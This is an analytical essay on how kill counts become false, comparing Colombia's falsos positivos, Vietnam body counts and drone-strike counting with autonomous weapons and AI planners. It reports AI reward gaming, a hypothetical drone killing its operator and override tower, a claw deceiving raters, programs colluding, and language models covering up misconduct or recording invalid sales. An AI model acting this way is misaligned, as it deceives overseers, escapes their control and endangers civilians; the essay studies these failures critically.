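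Outsiders often find it hard to tell how much a drone does on its own. "Autonomous guidance" may mean only that it can navigate without satellites. When the maker of the Lancet publicized a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, the reported upgrades suggested that AI might have guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

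Molfar Intelligence Institute argues that existing hardware and software allow an attacker to remove the operator altogether, and it gives a military reason for doing so. Without a good communications network, a remotely controlled long-range weapon can attack only fixed objects whose coordinates its users know in advance. A weapon that recognizes targets can search an area for moving ones, but this also gives it more opportunities to select the wrong target.

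### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

The idea that an autonomous weapon optimizes a score best fits a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because its developers reward the outcomes of its actions rather than correct labels. How much the policy can exploit the reward depends on which actions it can take.

The best-known military example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated gun duels between F-16 fighters. In the final, in August 2020, an agent developed by Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot by five duels to none. The agent favoured head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots because the two aircraft might collide, but a collision in the simulation would have killed nobody. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors could not determine perfectly.

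It is debatable whether this counts as specification gaming. The agent found a good tactic if the purpose was to win simulated duels, but it exploited something the contest left out if the purpose was to develop tactics that pilots could safely practise. The trials cannot show whether such an agent would shift to easier victims, because it had nobody to attack except its one opponent.

The most famous story of a weapon gaming its score never happened. On 1 June 2023, the *Guardian* reported that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences. Its operator sometimes refused permission to fire, so the drone killed the operator. When it was told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower that allowed the operator to override it. The Air Force denied running such a simulation.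 Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment, adding, "We've never run that experiment". Wood recounts that critics of autonomous weapons continued to cite the case.

The scenario is at least coherent as a thought experiment. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth ten points each, and the operator forbids attacks on two of them. The drone can earn 80 points if it obeys and 100 if nobody can stop it. A penalty of more than 20 points for killing the operator would remove that incentive, but the drone would still gain 20 points by destroying the tower. If the programmers instead awarded ten points for obeying a refusal, the drone would have no reason to silence the operator, but it could earn points by proposing targets that the operator was sure to reject.

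For the scenario to occur, the drone must also be able to attack its own side, and something in its training or planning must connect the operator or the tower with the lost points. A recognition drone wouldn't meet these requirements. If the programmers leave both the operator and the tower out of the simulation, reinforcement learning can't teach the drone to attack them. Wood argues that testing exists to find such behaviour and that the drone would fail the Pentagon's review. That is reasonable as long as the tests include an operator and a tower that the drone can attack.

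### Language-model planners

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. As a military planner, it might read an order to keep the enemy off a road, divide the work among several drones and revise the plan as reports come in. The company that built the model would have done most of the optimizing, often for customers with no connection to war. A commander could then add a new score in one sentence, for example by telling the model to destroy as many vehicles as possible before dark.

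Such a planner could have more freedom than any of the other weapons, since it could decide where to search, which targets to assign and when to stop. Armies can limit that freedom by letting the planner only propose plans, or choose only from targets people have approved. With those limits, a badly worded order may produce poor advice rather than an attack.

Bondar reports that Russian developers are adapting freely available language models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. But the autonomous drones she describes rely on image recognition, and the evidence on how language models choose targets comes from simulations. Unlike a mine or a recognition network, a language model could also write the report on what the weapon hit.

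## False reports, and whether they need a liar

A kill report can be false because a soldier lied, two pilots claimed the same target, a program learned to produce whatever is scored as a kill, or a language model described a poor result as a good one. If only liars produced false reports, replacing soldiers with machines would remove most of them. The Colombian *falsos positivos* are the best evidence that false reports require a liar, because soldiers advanced their careers by lying.

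### Civilians reported as guerrillas in Colombia

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, during a long war with two guerrilla armies, the FARC and the ELN. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes the rewards for killing guerrillas that followed. Soldiers could earn leave, medals, training courses and promotion. One soldier said that a kill earned his unit 15 days of leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important public holidays.

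In November 2005 Colombia's defence ministry issued Directive 29, a secret list of payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups and for seizing their weapons. The ministry intended the money for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received it. The directive limited the number of payments for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Units did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and after a killing they could produce the intelligence used to justify it.

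Commanders also turned the count into a quota. Much of the evidence comes from the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a court Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. In a communiqué on the Caribbean coast, the JEP (2025) cited a 2004 army circular that set a minimum number of kills and captures for a medal. From 2005, officers in one brigade had a minimum number of kills written into their service records. The target later became the previous year's total plus 20 percent, and then plus 10 percent, whatever the unit's size or purpose. Commanders ranked anti-kidnapping squads by kills, and members who reported kills received leave, special lunches, bicycles and household appliances. An artillery battalion with a supporting role began reporting combat kills after a senior commander threatened to remove officers who produced none.

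To meet these demands, soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, then killed them and put weapons on the bodies. They often chose petty criminals, homeless people or people with mental illnesses. Some of the staging was careless. Photographs published in 2010 showed one victim with his boots on the wrong feet and another with his finger on the trigger of a gun that, according to forensic tests, had not been fired.

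A soldier could not have kept up the false reports alone. According to the JEP, operations staff altered written orders to make invented missions look genuine. The commander of one anti-kidnapping squad spent at least 91 million pesos of secret funds on weapons, recruiters and other costs. Every kill that a special force on the coast reported in 2006 was illegal. The force also shared false results among other units, and its officers then took command of newer units that were expected to raise their counts. Semana's *Falsos positivos* (2026) reports that a retired general admitted giving a hundred commendations for irregular kills.

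The court examined 796 deaths that 19 units on the coast had reported as combat kills between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 of them, nearly 76 percent, were illegal killings. In 2021 it put the national total at 6,402 victims for 2002–2008. In April 2026 it raised this to 7,837, an increase that Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military* attributes to new sources and a longer period, 1990–2016. The sources included reports from victims and records from prosecutors, according to Dorado Suaza's *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837* (2026). El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) gives the latest count, from November 2026, as 7,961.

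That total comes from combining and cleaning many databases. The judges have established the circumstances of a smaller number of deaths, 2,702 between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. The court found that a de facto policy had made combat kills the main indicator of success, and it named ten retired generals as most responsible, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). They include Mario Montoya, a former head of the army, whom the court also accuses of covering up the killings, according to Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026). Montoya has refused to accept responsibility, and his case is going to an adversarial process.

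### Careers and courts

Acemoglu and colleagues used yearly data on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010 to examine whether ambition and weak courts could explain where the killings happened. Their counts of *falsos positivos* were independent of the army's figures. They came from a Jesuit research centre, which used press coverage and reports from clergy and others in the field. The average municipality had 0.01 incidents a year before 2003, 0.132 from 2003 to 2008, and 0.007 after that. Deaths of real guerrillas and paramilitaries fell between the first two periods, from 1.27 a year to 0.87. The civilians were therefore unlikely to be simply accidental victims of fiercer fighting, but national totals cannot rule this out because the guerrillas were also retreating to remoter areas.

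The economists therefore compared municipalities. The army had grown so quickly that it ran short of generals and put colonels in charge of some brigades. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel had more to gain from a high count than a general did. The economists measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial officials. They then tested whether *falsos positivos* rose more during the years of strong rewards, 2003–2008, where colonels led more of the brigades and where courts were weaker. They controlled for lasting differences between municipalities and for nationwide changes from year to year.

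*Falsos positivos* rose more both where colonels led more of the brigades and where courts were weaker. The estimate for colonels was 0.032 on a logarithmic scale, about twice its standard error. A municipality where colonels led every brigade therefore had roughly 0.03 more incidents a year than one under generals, about a quarter of the average. The national effect was smaller because colonels led only about 22 percent of brigades. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that putting generals in charge everywhere would have cut *falsos positivos* by 6 to 7 percent, and bringing every court up to the best level by about 10 percent. Neither change would have altered the number of real kills by much more than 2 percent.

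The better evidence of deliberate killing comes from comparing places with weaker and stronger courts. A judge who never investigates makes it much easier to pass off a murdered civilian as a guerrilla, but has little effect on whether real guerrillas die in combat. Killings of civilians rose more where courts were weak, but real kills did not. If the civilians had died by accident during honest operations, both should have risen more there.

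Brigade XI shows how much a commander could matter. Colonel Borja, who led a special unit there, confessed to 57 *falsos positivos*. He said that his superior, Colonel Peña, set targets for kills and wanted the brigade to top the national ranking. After a general took over the brigade, investigated its reports and dismissed Borja, reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects", because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. The result for colonels is the more fragile of the two. It shrinks by 30 to 50 percent when the analysis allows each municipality its own trend, and it usually loses statistical significance without the control variables. Colonels may also have been less experienced or worse at keeping discipline. But the difference disappeared in 2009, after the rewards ended,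 although colonels still led many brigades.

Even if the estimates are right, they measure only the extra killing associated with colonels. They cannot measure the effect of the rewards that every brigade faced, which Acemoglu and colleagues suspect was much larger. The study is therefore evidence that ambition made matters worse, but not that false reports would stop among people with no promotion to win.

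American generals described similar pressure in Vietnam. Douglas Kinnard sent a 60-item survey to 173 Army generals who had commanded there between 1965 and 1972 (War Room, 2026), and 67 percent completed it, according to a description of his book at World of Books. *Vietnam War body count controversy*, citing a history by Lewis Sorley, reports that 61 percent said the body count was "often inflated", which is about 70 generals if the percentage is of those who replied. One general wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. The survey shows what senior officers believed, and they could not always tell whether a false report from below was a lie or a mistake.

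### A model of false kills

Acemoglu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of an officer who can make two kinds of effort. Good effort, a_T, produces real kills. Bad effort, a_F, produces false ones, which here means civilians whom the unit reports as guerrillas. Without the random noise that the full model includes, the results are

q_T = a_T

q_F = χa_T + a_F

where q_T and q_F are the logarithms of the numbers of real and false kills. The symbol χ (chi) measures how far honest fighting also kills civilians by accident. The officer's superiors cannot see q_T and q_F separately. They reward the credited output,

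q_T + αq_F

where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily a false kill passes as a real one. In Colombia, α was high where courts were weak.

Each unit of credited output is worth πs to the officer, where s is the strength of the army's reward and π is how much the officer cares about it. An ambitious colonel has a high π. The burden on the officer is ½c_T·a_T² for effort a_T on real kills and ½c_F·a_F² for effort a_F on false ones. The constants c_T and c_F set how burdensome each kind of effort is, and the squares mean that each further bit of effort adds more burden than the last.

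An officer who wants the largest difference between reward and cost will add effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Extra bad effort earns πsα and costs c_F·a_F. Extra good effort earns πs for the real kills and a further πsαχ for accidental civilian deaths that pass as kills, and it costs c_T·a_T. If neither kind of effort makes the other easier or harder, the officer therefore chooses

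a_T = πs(1 + αχ)/c_T

a_F = πsα/c_F

Suppose that πs = 1, c_T = 2, c_F = 1 and χ = 0.1. If α is 0, so that no false kill passes, good effort is 0.5 and bad effort is 0. If α is 0.5, good effort is 0.525 and bad effort is 0.5. Because the outputs are logarithms of kill counts, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases real kills by about 2.5 percent and false kills by about 65 percent.

Staging a killing also takes time that a unit could spend fighting. The full model represents this by adding δ·a_T·a_F to the cost, where δ (delta) measures how much the two kinds of effort interfere with each other. With δ = 0.5 in the same example, raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowers good effort (fighting) from 0.5 to about 0.46, while the count the army receives goes up.

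### What the model means for a machine

The formulas assume that false kills earn credit, but they have no term for dishonesty, so they can also describe a machine trained to earn credit.

A weapon has no career, but π matters only through the product πs, and in training the counterpart of that product is the weight that programmers give to credited kills compared with penalties for lost time, wasted ammunition or mistakes. They can make this weight as large as they like. The counterpart of α is how readily the scorer accepts a false kill, whether the scorer is a person watching video, a sensor or another program. Bad effort is any behaviour that earns credit without killing an enemy, such as firing at a wreck that the scorer will count again. The time and ammunition it uses count against it, as does any penalty the programmers included. Guilt or fear of prison, which a machine does not feel,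 might also deter a soldier.

If πs is zero in this model, so that ambition plays no part, bad effort disappears, but so does good effort, because nothing rewards it. To get real kills without false ones, an army has to lower α or make bad effort harder or riskier, for instance by heavily penalizing every false claim that an inspection uncovers.

The comparison is limited because the model describes someone who has already found the best mix of efforts. Neither a mine nor a drone with a fixed rule searches for that mix, though the drone's developers or buyers may. A policy in training has to produce a false kill by chance before it can learn to repeat it. Many simulators also record exactly which simulated tanks have been destroyed, and α is close to zero if the reward uses that record. The risk is greater when credit depends on what a camera shows or a person believes.

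### Honest counts that come out too high

During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, pilots usually attacked Serbian forces in Kosovo from high altitude. In June, General Henry Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign had destroyed about 120 tanks. A NATO team then surveyed the ground and found the wrecks of only 26 tanks and self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000) reported that 14 of the 26 were tanks. In September 1999, after the survey, NATO lowered its claim to 93 tanks.

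A pilot could contribute to the higher figure in good faith. The Serbs built decoys that looked convincing from the air, and two pilots could each report the same tank. The true number may also be well above the ground survey's 14, because Serbian troops could have towed wrecks away before the team arrived. Newsweek reported that senior officers had wanted a higher figure than the survey supported. Honest error therefore explains the pilots' claims better than it explains everything NATO later did with them.

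Repeated counting can also inflate a total, even when every count is honest, if only the highest count is reported. The young officers in the Army's 1970 study of professionalism said that superiors had told them to go out and recount until they had enough. Suppose a patrol faces ten bodies in thick undergrowth, and each count is equally likely to be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12. If the patrol counts five times and reports the highest number, it will report 11 or 12 more than nine times in ten.

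Software could make the same error. Suppose a program checks 20 frames of video of a vehicle after an attack, and in each frame it has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking an intact vehicle for a destroyed one. If it records a kill whenever any frame appears to show one, it will count 64 percent of the surviving vehicles as destroyed. Requiring most of the frames to show a destroyed vehicle would almost eliminate the problem. Even if sensors replace lying soldiers, then, decoys, double claims and a rule that keeps the most favourable picture all push the count upwards.

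### The claw that only seemed to grasp

A machine can also learn to cause its scorer's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, retells a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robotic claw to pick up an object. They showed a person pairs of short video clips of the claw and asked which clip came closer to the goal, rather than writing a reward function themselves. The system inferred a reward from many such choices and trained the claw's policy on it.

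The person saw the scene from a single angle. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't touching it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The claw produced false grasps without any motive to deceive. It began by moving at random, and some movements happened to look like a grasp. People preferred those clips, so training made the movements more common. In the Colombian model's terms, α was high because people could not tell a real grasp from a false one in a flat picture, and bad effort was easy because hovering in front of a camera takes less skill than gripping something. The added cues lowered α, much as a good investigator would have done in Colombia.

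This is the clearest evidence that a count can be false without anyone lying, but it comes from a simple task in a simulation. A drone could learn something similar if people scored it on video from its own camera. A large flash close to the lens might look like a destroyed vehicle, and training would then favour whatever angle of approach produced the largest flash. Ukraine already gives its drone units points for hits that it checks on video, but those points go to people. A drone could learn from such scores only if developers used them in training or to choose between versions of its software.

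The Colombian soldiers spread their methods over several years as they changed units, whereas a trick that a policy has learned is present in every weapon that runs the same software. Such a trick may also be easier to remove, because developers who notice it can correct the scorer and retrain the policy, as the researchers did with the claw.

### Whether collusion needs people

In Colombia, those who killed, those who wrote the orders and those who should have checked them often shared an interest in the same false number. Separate programs might come to cooperate in a similar way. The closest evidence is a failure that Dharna and colleagues describe in one use of PAIRED, a training method that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020.

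PAIRED trains three programs together. The protagonist is the one researchers want to improve, the antagonist attempts the same tasks, and the adversary sets those tasks. The adversary and the antagonist are both rewarded according to how far the antagonist outscores the protagonist. If the antagonist scores 80 and the protagonist 50, their reward is 30. The adversary should therefore set tasks that are hard for the protagonist but still possible, since the antagonist has to succeed at them.

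Dennis and colleagues tried the method on a robotics task in which the adversary could change the resistance of a robot's joints as the robot moved. The adversary appeared to tell the two learners apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The gap between their scores grew, but the gap no longer showed that the protagonist had something to learn.

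The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary recognized its partner, the antagonist. The two learners may have begun to move through different positions, so that a position revealed which of them was moving. Dharna and colleagues add that the antagonist might have learned to return to positions the adversary could identify. If only the adversary adapted, this was one-sided favouritism. It was collusion in the fuller sense only if the antagonist adapted as well, which nobody has shown.

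The case still suggests that programs can favour each other without any agreement or understanding, provided they share a reward and at least one can recognize the other. An army could create these conditions by accident if it trained a drone together with a damage-assessment program and rewarded both for every confirmed kill. The assessor would then get more reward by confirming doubtful kills, even if the drone never changed its behaviour. If engineers instead trained the assessor separately, on vehicles whose condition they had checked, and penalized wrong confirmations as heavily as missed ones, its training would not reward it for favouring the drone.

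Some kinds of collusion would still need people. A drone cannot plant a rifle on a body or pay a recruiter, and it cannot rewrite last week's orders unless someone gives it access to the files.

### Reports written by language models

Unlike the claw, which produced a misleading picture, a language model can write a false sentence. If the model plans an attack and reports the result, an officer may read only its summary. Experiments give some reason for concern, although none of them tested weapons.

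In a 2024 experiment that Dharna and colleagues mention, Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to act as a stock trader in a simulated company. The model engaged in insider trading and then tried to cover it up. A military equivalent would be a planner that attacked a forbidden building and left the attack out of its report. Dharna and colleagues group the experiment with highly staged tests of whether a model will behave manipulatively, so it shows that a cover-up is possible but not how common one would be.

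A model can also exaggerate its success when it has no misconduct to hide. Dharna and colleagues note that language models can manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look as good as possible. A planner might send drones against twelve vehicles, damage two and report a successful strike on the column. It could mislead just as badly by leaving out that cloud had hidden the target and nobody had seen whether the bomb hit it.

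Not every false report is a lie. A model may overstate a result because it misjudged its work, because its training rewarded reports that sounded successful, or because it represents the truth internally but reports something else. All three mislead a commander who relies on the report, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions may help a model that misjudged its work, but they may do little while its training rewards reports of success. They did little in Colombia, where the defence ministry took steps in 2006 and 2007 to favour captures over kills and make results more transparent, while brigade commanders went on demanding kills.

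An army could reduce its dependence on such reports by requiring the model to attach evidence for each claimed kill and to mark any result it could not observe as unknown. It would also have to avoid grading the model on how many successes it reports. Otherwise the model could earn credit just by writing that it succeeded, which is far easier than staging a combat scene, as a soldier might.

### When a machine's report is objective

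Arkin's hope that robots could report objectively on everyone's conduct is reasonable for a recorder that isn't rewarded for the result. A sealed log of when a weapon fired and at what could have exposed many of the staged fights in Colombia. Acemoglu and colleagues quote an economist's rule against performance pay where "a person both diagnoses and cures the problem". The same problem arises when a weapon both attacks a target and certifies its destruction, if its training rewards certified kills.

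False reports can occur even when the recorder is honest. The camera in the claw experiment worked perfectly, but the policy still earned false credit because it controlled what was in view. A drone with a fixed camera changes the view whenever it turns. Arkin's hope therefore holds when the weapon cannot influence its scorer by changing the scorer's judgement or arranging the evidence. Assessing damage from a second aircraft would help, as long as the attacking drone cannot direct the second aircraft and nobody rewards the second aircraft for confirming kills.

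People can also influence a scorer. In the Colombian model, an officer may benefit from weaker courts because they raise α, which makes false kills worth more. Acemoglu and colleagues found some evidence of this. During the years of strong rewards, complaints about judicial officials grew as a share of all complaints in places where colonels led more brigades. They interpret the result cautiously because, in some versions of the analysis, those places already differed before the rewards began. Officers who dislike what a drone's log shows could similarly replace the assessment software or change its threshold.

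Someone must also be willing to act on an accurate record. Since at least early 2006, brigade commanders on Colombia's coast had received complaints, some from the International Committee of the Red Cross, about widespread killings, and had dismissed them as "legal warfare" against the army. A United Nations investigator later cited estimates that as many as 98.5 percent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

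## Changed definitions of the enemy, and who changes them

Colombian soldiers had to plant weapons on dead civilians to count them as guerrillas, because the army's definition excluded civilians. If a looser definition treats everyone in a valley as an enemy, a soldier can accurately report a dead farmer and still raise the count.

### The rule of thumb and free-fire zones

MACV's written rule already let units count any dead man of fighting age, but troops in the field went further. Philip Caputo, a marine officer who later became a journalist, recalled their rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC" (Viet Cong). *Vietnam War body count controversy* quotes him explaining that unit commanders were under intense pressure to produce corpses and passed that pressure on to their men. By MACV's standard, a report that counted unarmed women or children as enemy dead was false, but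 a marine who had learned only the rule of thumb could make such a report without thinking he was lying.

Free-fire zones gave a similar presumption official backing. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, from a veterans' website, describes these zones as areas cleared of civilians, where troops assumed that anyone left was hostile. Elsewhere, troops needed permission from South Vietnamese officials for all but clearly defensive fire. In *Free Fire Zones*, Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, writes that American commanders adopted the practice because many villages sheltered guerrillas, who often dressed like peasants. The Pentagon's rules eventually required troops to remove civilians before shelling a village at will. But civilians who remained were also presumed hostile. Some could not read the warning leaflets, and hurried evacuations left many people behind.

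Type Investigations (2008) reported on a letter from an American sergeant, who wrote that troops excused attacks on villages because the area was a free-fire zone. His unit also shot anyone who ran. Helicopters would hover over a man in the fields until he got scared and ran, and then the crew would shoot him. This is one soldier's account, but it shows how a crew could make a person fit the definition of an enemy.

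The legality of the zones is disputed. Charlie Company says a zone did not release a commander from the laws of war. Simons argues that the zones, as the Pentagon defined them, severely violated those laws, because a warning to leave does not make everyone who stays a lawful target.

### The militia that MACV left out

In 1967 MACV improved its figures by narrowing the definition of the enemy. It was predicting that enemy losses would soon pass the crossover point, and a sudden rise in its estimate of enemy strength would have undermined that prediction. Harold Ford describes the dispute that followed in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history written for the CIA. The agency's analysts thought the enemy's military and political organization in South Vietnam numbered about 500,000, but MACV refused to go above 300,000. Much of the gap was irregulars such as hamlet militias, many of whom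 fought only part of the time.

The pressure came from people who feared bad publicity. In September 1967 the CIA sent George Carver to Saigon to agree on a figure. He cabled home that General Westmoreland had apparently given his staff what amounted to an order not to exceed 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme, told Carver over dinner that the true figure was "beside the point", because a larger figure would leak and cause a public disaster. Westmoreland's deputy had warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher number.

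Carver gave way, and the two sides agreed on 249,000 for the enemy's military forces and 85,000 for political personnel, with no figure for the irregulars. CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* lists the self-defence forces as "Unquantified" in a table of the agreed categories. MACV then announced that enemy strength had fallen by 43,000, although much of that fall came from leaving one category blank.

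MACV officers justified leaving the irregulars out by saying that they were hard to classify, that intelligence on them was poor and that they mattered little in combat. Another CIA paper accepted MACV's categories as a reasonable definition of the combat threat, but said that the full threat from the insurgency also included the militias and the political organization. The political scientist James Wirtz has treated the controversy as a disagreement over definitions. Moïse calls that a misunderstanding and points to intelligence officers who said their superiors had made them compile estimates they did not believe.

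The officers' statements support Moïse. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who headed the MACV section responsible for the estimate, told a CIA analyst that he personally agreed with the figure of 500,000 but that "our hands are tied". Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended MACV's total in Saigon, later admitted that he had not believed it either. MACV had fixed the total before answering the legitimate question of whether a part-time militiaman is a soldier. Carver kept defending the agreement, arguing that the enemy could not follow up its Tet Offensive of January 1968, so the agreed figures must have been roughly right. Ford notes, however, that local and irregular forces played a large part in that offensive.

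MACV's two definitions also contradicted each other, because a hamlet militiaman did not count towards enemy strength while he was alive but could count as a confirmed kill once he was dead.

### Military-age men in drone strikes

In 2012 The New York Times reported that President Barack Obama had accepted a way of counting drone casualties that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants", unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths. According to ProPublica, the newspaper said this method had allowed Obama's counterterrorism adviser to claim in June 2011 that strikes had caused no civilian deaths for nearly a year. The pressure was to keep the civilian toll low, but the method also raises the number of enemy dead. For example, if a strike kills seven men and analysts can identify two of them as fighters, the method records seven enemies and no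 civilians. Counting the unidentified men as civilians would give two enemies and five civilians.

It is unclear how broad the presumption was. An unnamed official described a narrower version to ProPublica, in which analysts who knew that people in a house were building explosives or plotting an attack assumed that all the men there were involved. Some CIA officials disliked the method, and The Intercept (2014) repeats one official's description of it as "guilt by association". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and that in Afghanistan the similar term "fighting-age males" could cover anyone from 15 to 70.

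The US government later denied the broad version. ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, said in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) that the government did not count all military-age males near a target as combatants. It counted a person as a non-combatant if there was not enough evidence that they were a combatant. The summary reported 2,372–2,581 combatant deaths and 64–116 non-combatant deaths from 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015. Non-governmental organizations' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900.

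ODNI attributed the difference partly to secret intelligence that outsiders lacked and partly to enemy misinformation. But it did not say in its statement how much evidence was enough, or whether the practice had changed since 2012. Assessments made from the air are also open to doubt. The Intercept (2016) cites a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in which ground investigators confirmed civilian casualties. The first air assessments had missed the casualties in 19 of those cases.

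### Where the definition sits in a machine

An autonomous weapon needs a definition before it can attack anything, and people can change that definition in several places.

One definition of the enemy is the set of labels in the training data. If labelers mark every man carrying a long object as a fighter, the network will learn to classify farmers with hoes as fighters. It will also score well on any test that uses the same labels.

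Changing the confidence threshold for a strike also changes who counts as an enemy. Sylvia (2025) argues that, if a system is otherwise accurate, a high threshold reduces civilian deaths from misidentification, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Suppose 200 fighters live among 9,800 civilians. At a high threshold, the software flags 60 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians, or 120 fighters and 98 civilians. At a lower threshold, it flags 90 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of the civilians, or 180 fighters and 490 civilians. If the army counts everyone flagged as an enemy, the total it could report rises from 218 to 670, although the number of fighters flagged rises by only half.

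The target profile is the set of features that triggers force. Blanchard and Bruun explain that an autonomous weapon compares sensor data with profiles that people programmed in advance. For an anti-tank mine, the profile may be little more than a weight. The sergeant's "anyone who ran" would also work as a profile, and a drone flying low over a field would make people run. If the drone's training rewarded credited kills and the simulation included civilians who run when frightened, it could learn to fly low to make people match the profile.

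A boundary on a map can also define the enemy. An area-denial weapon programmed to strike anyone inside a boundary creates a free-fire zone. Its rule makes location sufficient evidence that a person is an enemy, a presumption Simons considers unlawful. Soldiers in a free-fire zone could still recognize children and hold their fire. The weapon can do so only if its designers have given it a way to recognize children and a rule to spare them. An officer can also make a village a target by moving the boundary a few hundred metres, without changing the recognition software.

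### When the machine could change the definition

A weapon could change its own target profile if it kept learning from its own strikes. A mine cannot do this, and neither can a drone whose network stays fixed after training. Suppose a drone saves a picture of everything it hits, labels it "enemy" and trains on the result. After it kills a farmer carrying a hoe, it will classify the next farmer with a hoe as an enemy with higher confidence. Its measured accuracy would not necessarily fall, because the drone also supplies the test labels. Russia's Mushtra-E retraining system could develop this fault if nobody checked the labels.

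A weapon that could adjust its threshold would have a reason to lower it wherever dead civilians pass as fighters. Suppose it gains one point for each credited kill and loses nine for each civilian death that an inspection exposes. Let c be the probability that the target is a fighter, and let α, as in the Colombian model, measure how easily a false kill passes as a real one, here as a probability. The expected score from firing is

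c + (1 − c)α − 9(1 − c)(1 − α)

and the score from holding fire is zero. If inspections expose every civilian death, α is 0 and firing pays only when c is above 0.9. If half of the dead civilians pass as fighters, the threshold falls to 0.8. If nine in ten pass, firing pays at any probability above zero. The programmers have not changed the penalty, but weak inspections have removed most of its effect. In a free-fire zone where everyone counts as an enemy, α is 1.

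A language model could change the definition of the enemy when it interprets an order. If a commander tells it to destroy enemy vehicles and avoid civilian ones, it has to classify a pickup truck parked outside a barracks. If the commander also wants twenty vehicles destroyed by dark, classifying the truck as military would help the model reach that number.

Experiments with office tasks give some idea of how often models do this. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their users did not want. In the setting closest to a kill quota, the model plays a sales agent who is $45,000 short of a sales quota on the last day of the quarter. Its emails contain one valid sale, worth $30,024, and four that break the company's rules. For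 example, one customer wants a 21 percent discount when the limit is 10 percent, and another still needs his chief executive's approval. The model can reach the quota only by recording a sale that does not qualify, and the spreadsheet adds up whatever it records.

In another setting, the model had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and could pass an automatic check by inventing a summary of the missing one. As a customer-service agent, it could send its rating link mainly to friendly customers. As an email assistant, it could hide a message recommending a better assistant. Two settings used programming problems with one incorrect test, and two used multiple-choice questions that rewarded a wrong or undesirable answer.

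All the leading models gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The sales task was among the three settings with the highest average rates. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning that improved their reasoning. The rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent of its earlier level. The average increase was 301 percent on programming tasks and 43 percent on the others, which are closer to deciding what counts as a target.

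Clear instructions reduced gaming. When the researchers told models not to record invalid sales, gaming in that setting fell almost to zero. When they allowed models to skip an impossible summary, the rate fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. An army could let a planner report that it had found too few lawful targets. But the researchers knew which loopholes they were closing, and they expect such instructions to work less well where designers cannot foresee every loophole. The leading models they tested date from 2025, and none of the tasks involved force. The study therefore shows that a model may stretch a category to meet a quota, but it gives no basis for predicting how often a military planner would do so.

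### Lavender and Gospel

People can also change the definition by approving whatever the software proposes. The most detailed account of this comes from Gaza, where Israel has used software to help find targets since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a system that marked people as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched, and its list reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. Its training data included some civil defence workers, so the labels may have widened the definition before anyone chose a threshold score.

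The Jerusalem Post reports that three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that factors such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing addresses and phone numbers could raise a person's score. Civilians who have fled their homes may also change addresses often.

Abraham's sources said that officers approved targets quickly. One, quoted in Longreads (2024), described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the person was male, although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. On a list of 37,000, that would be about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in just over 200 hours. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker.

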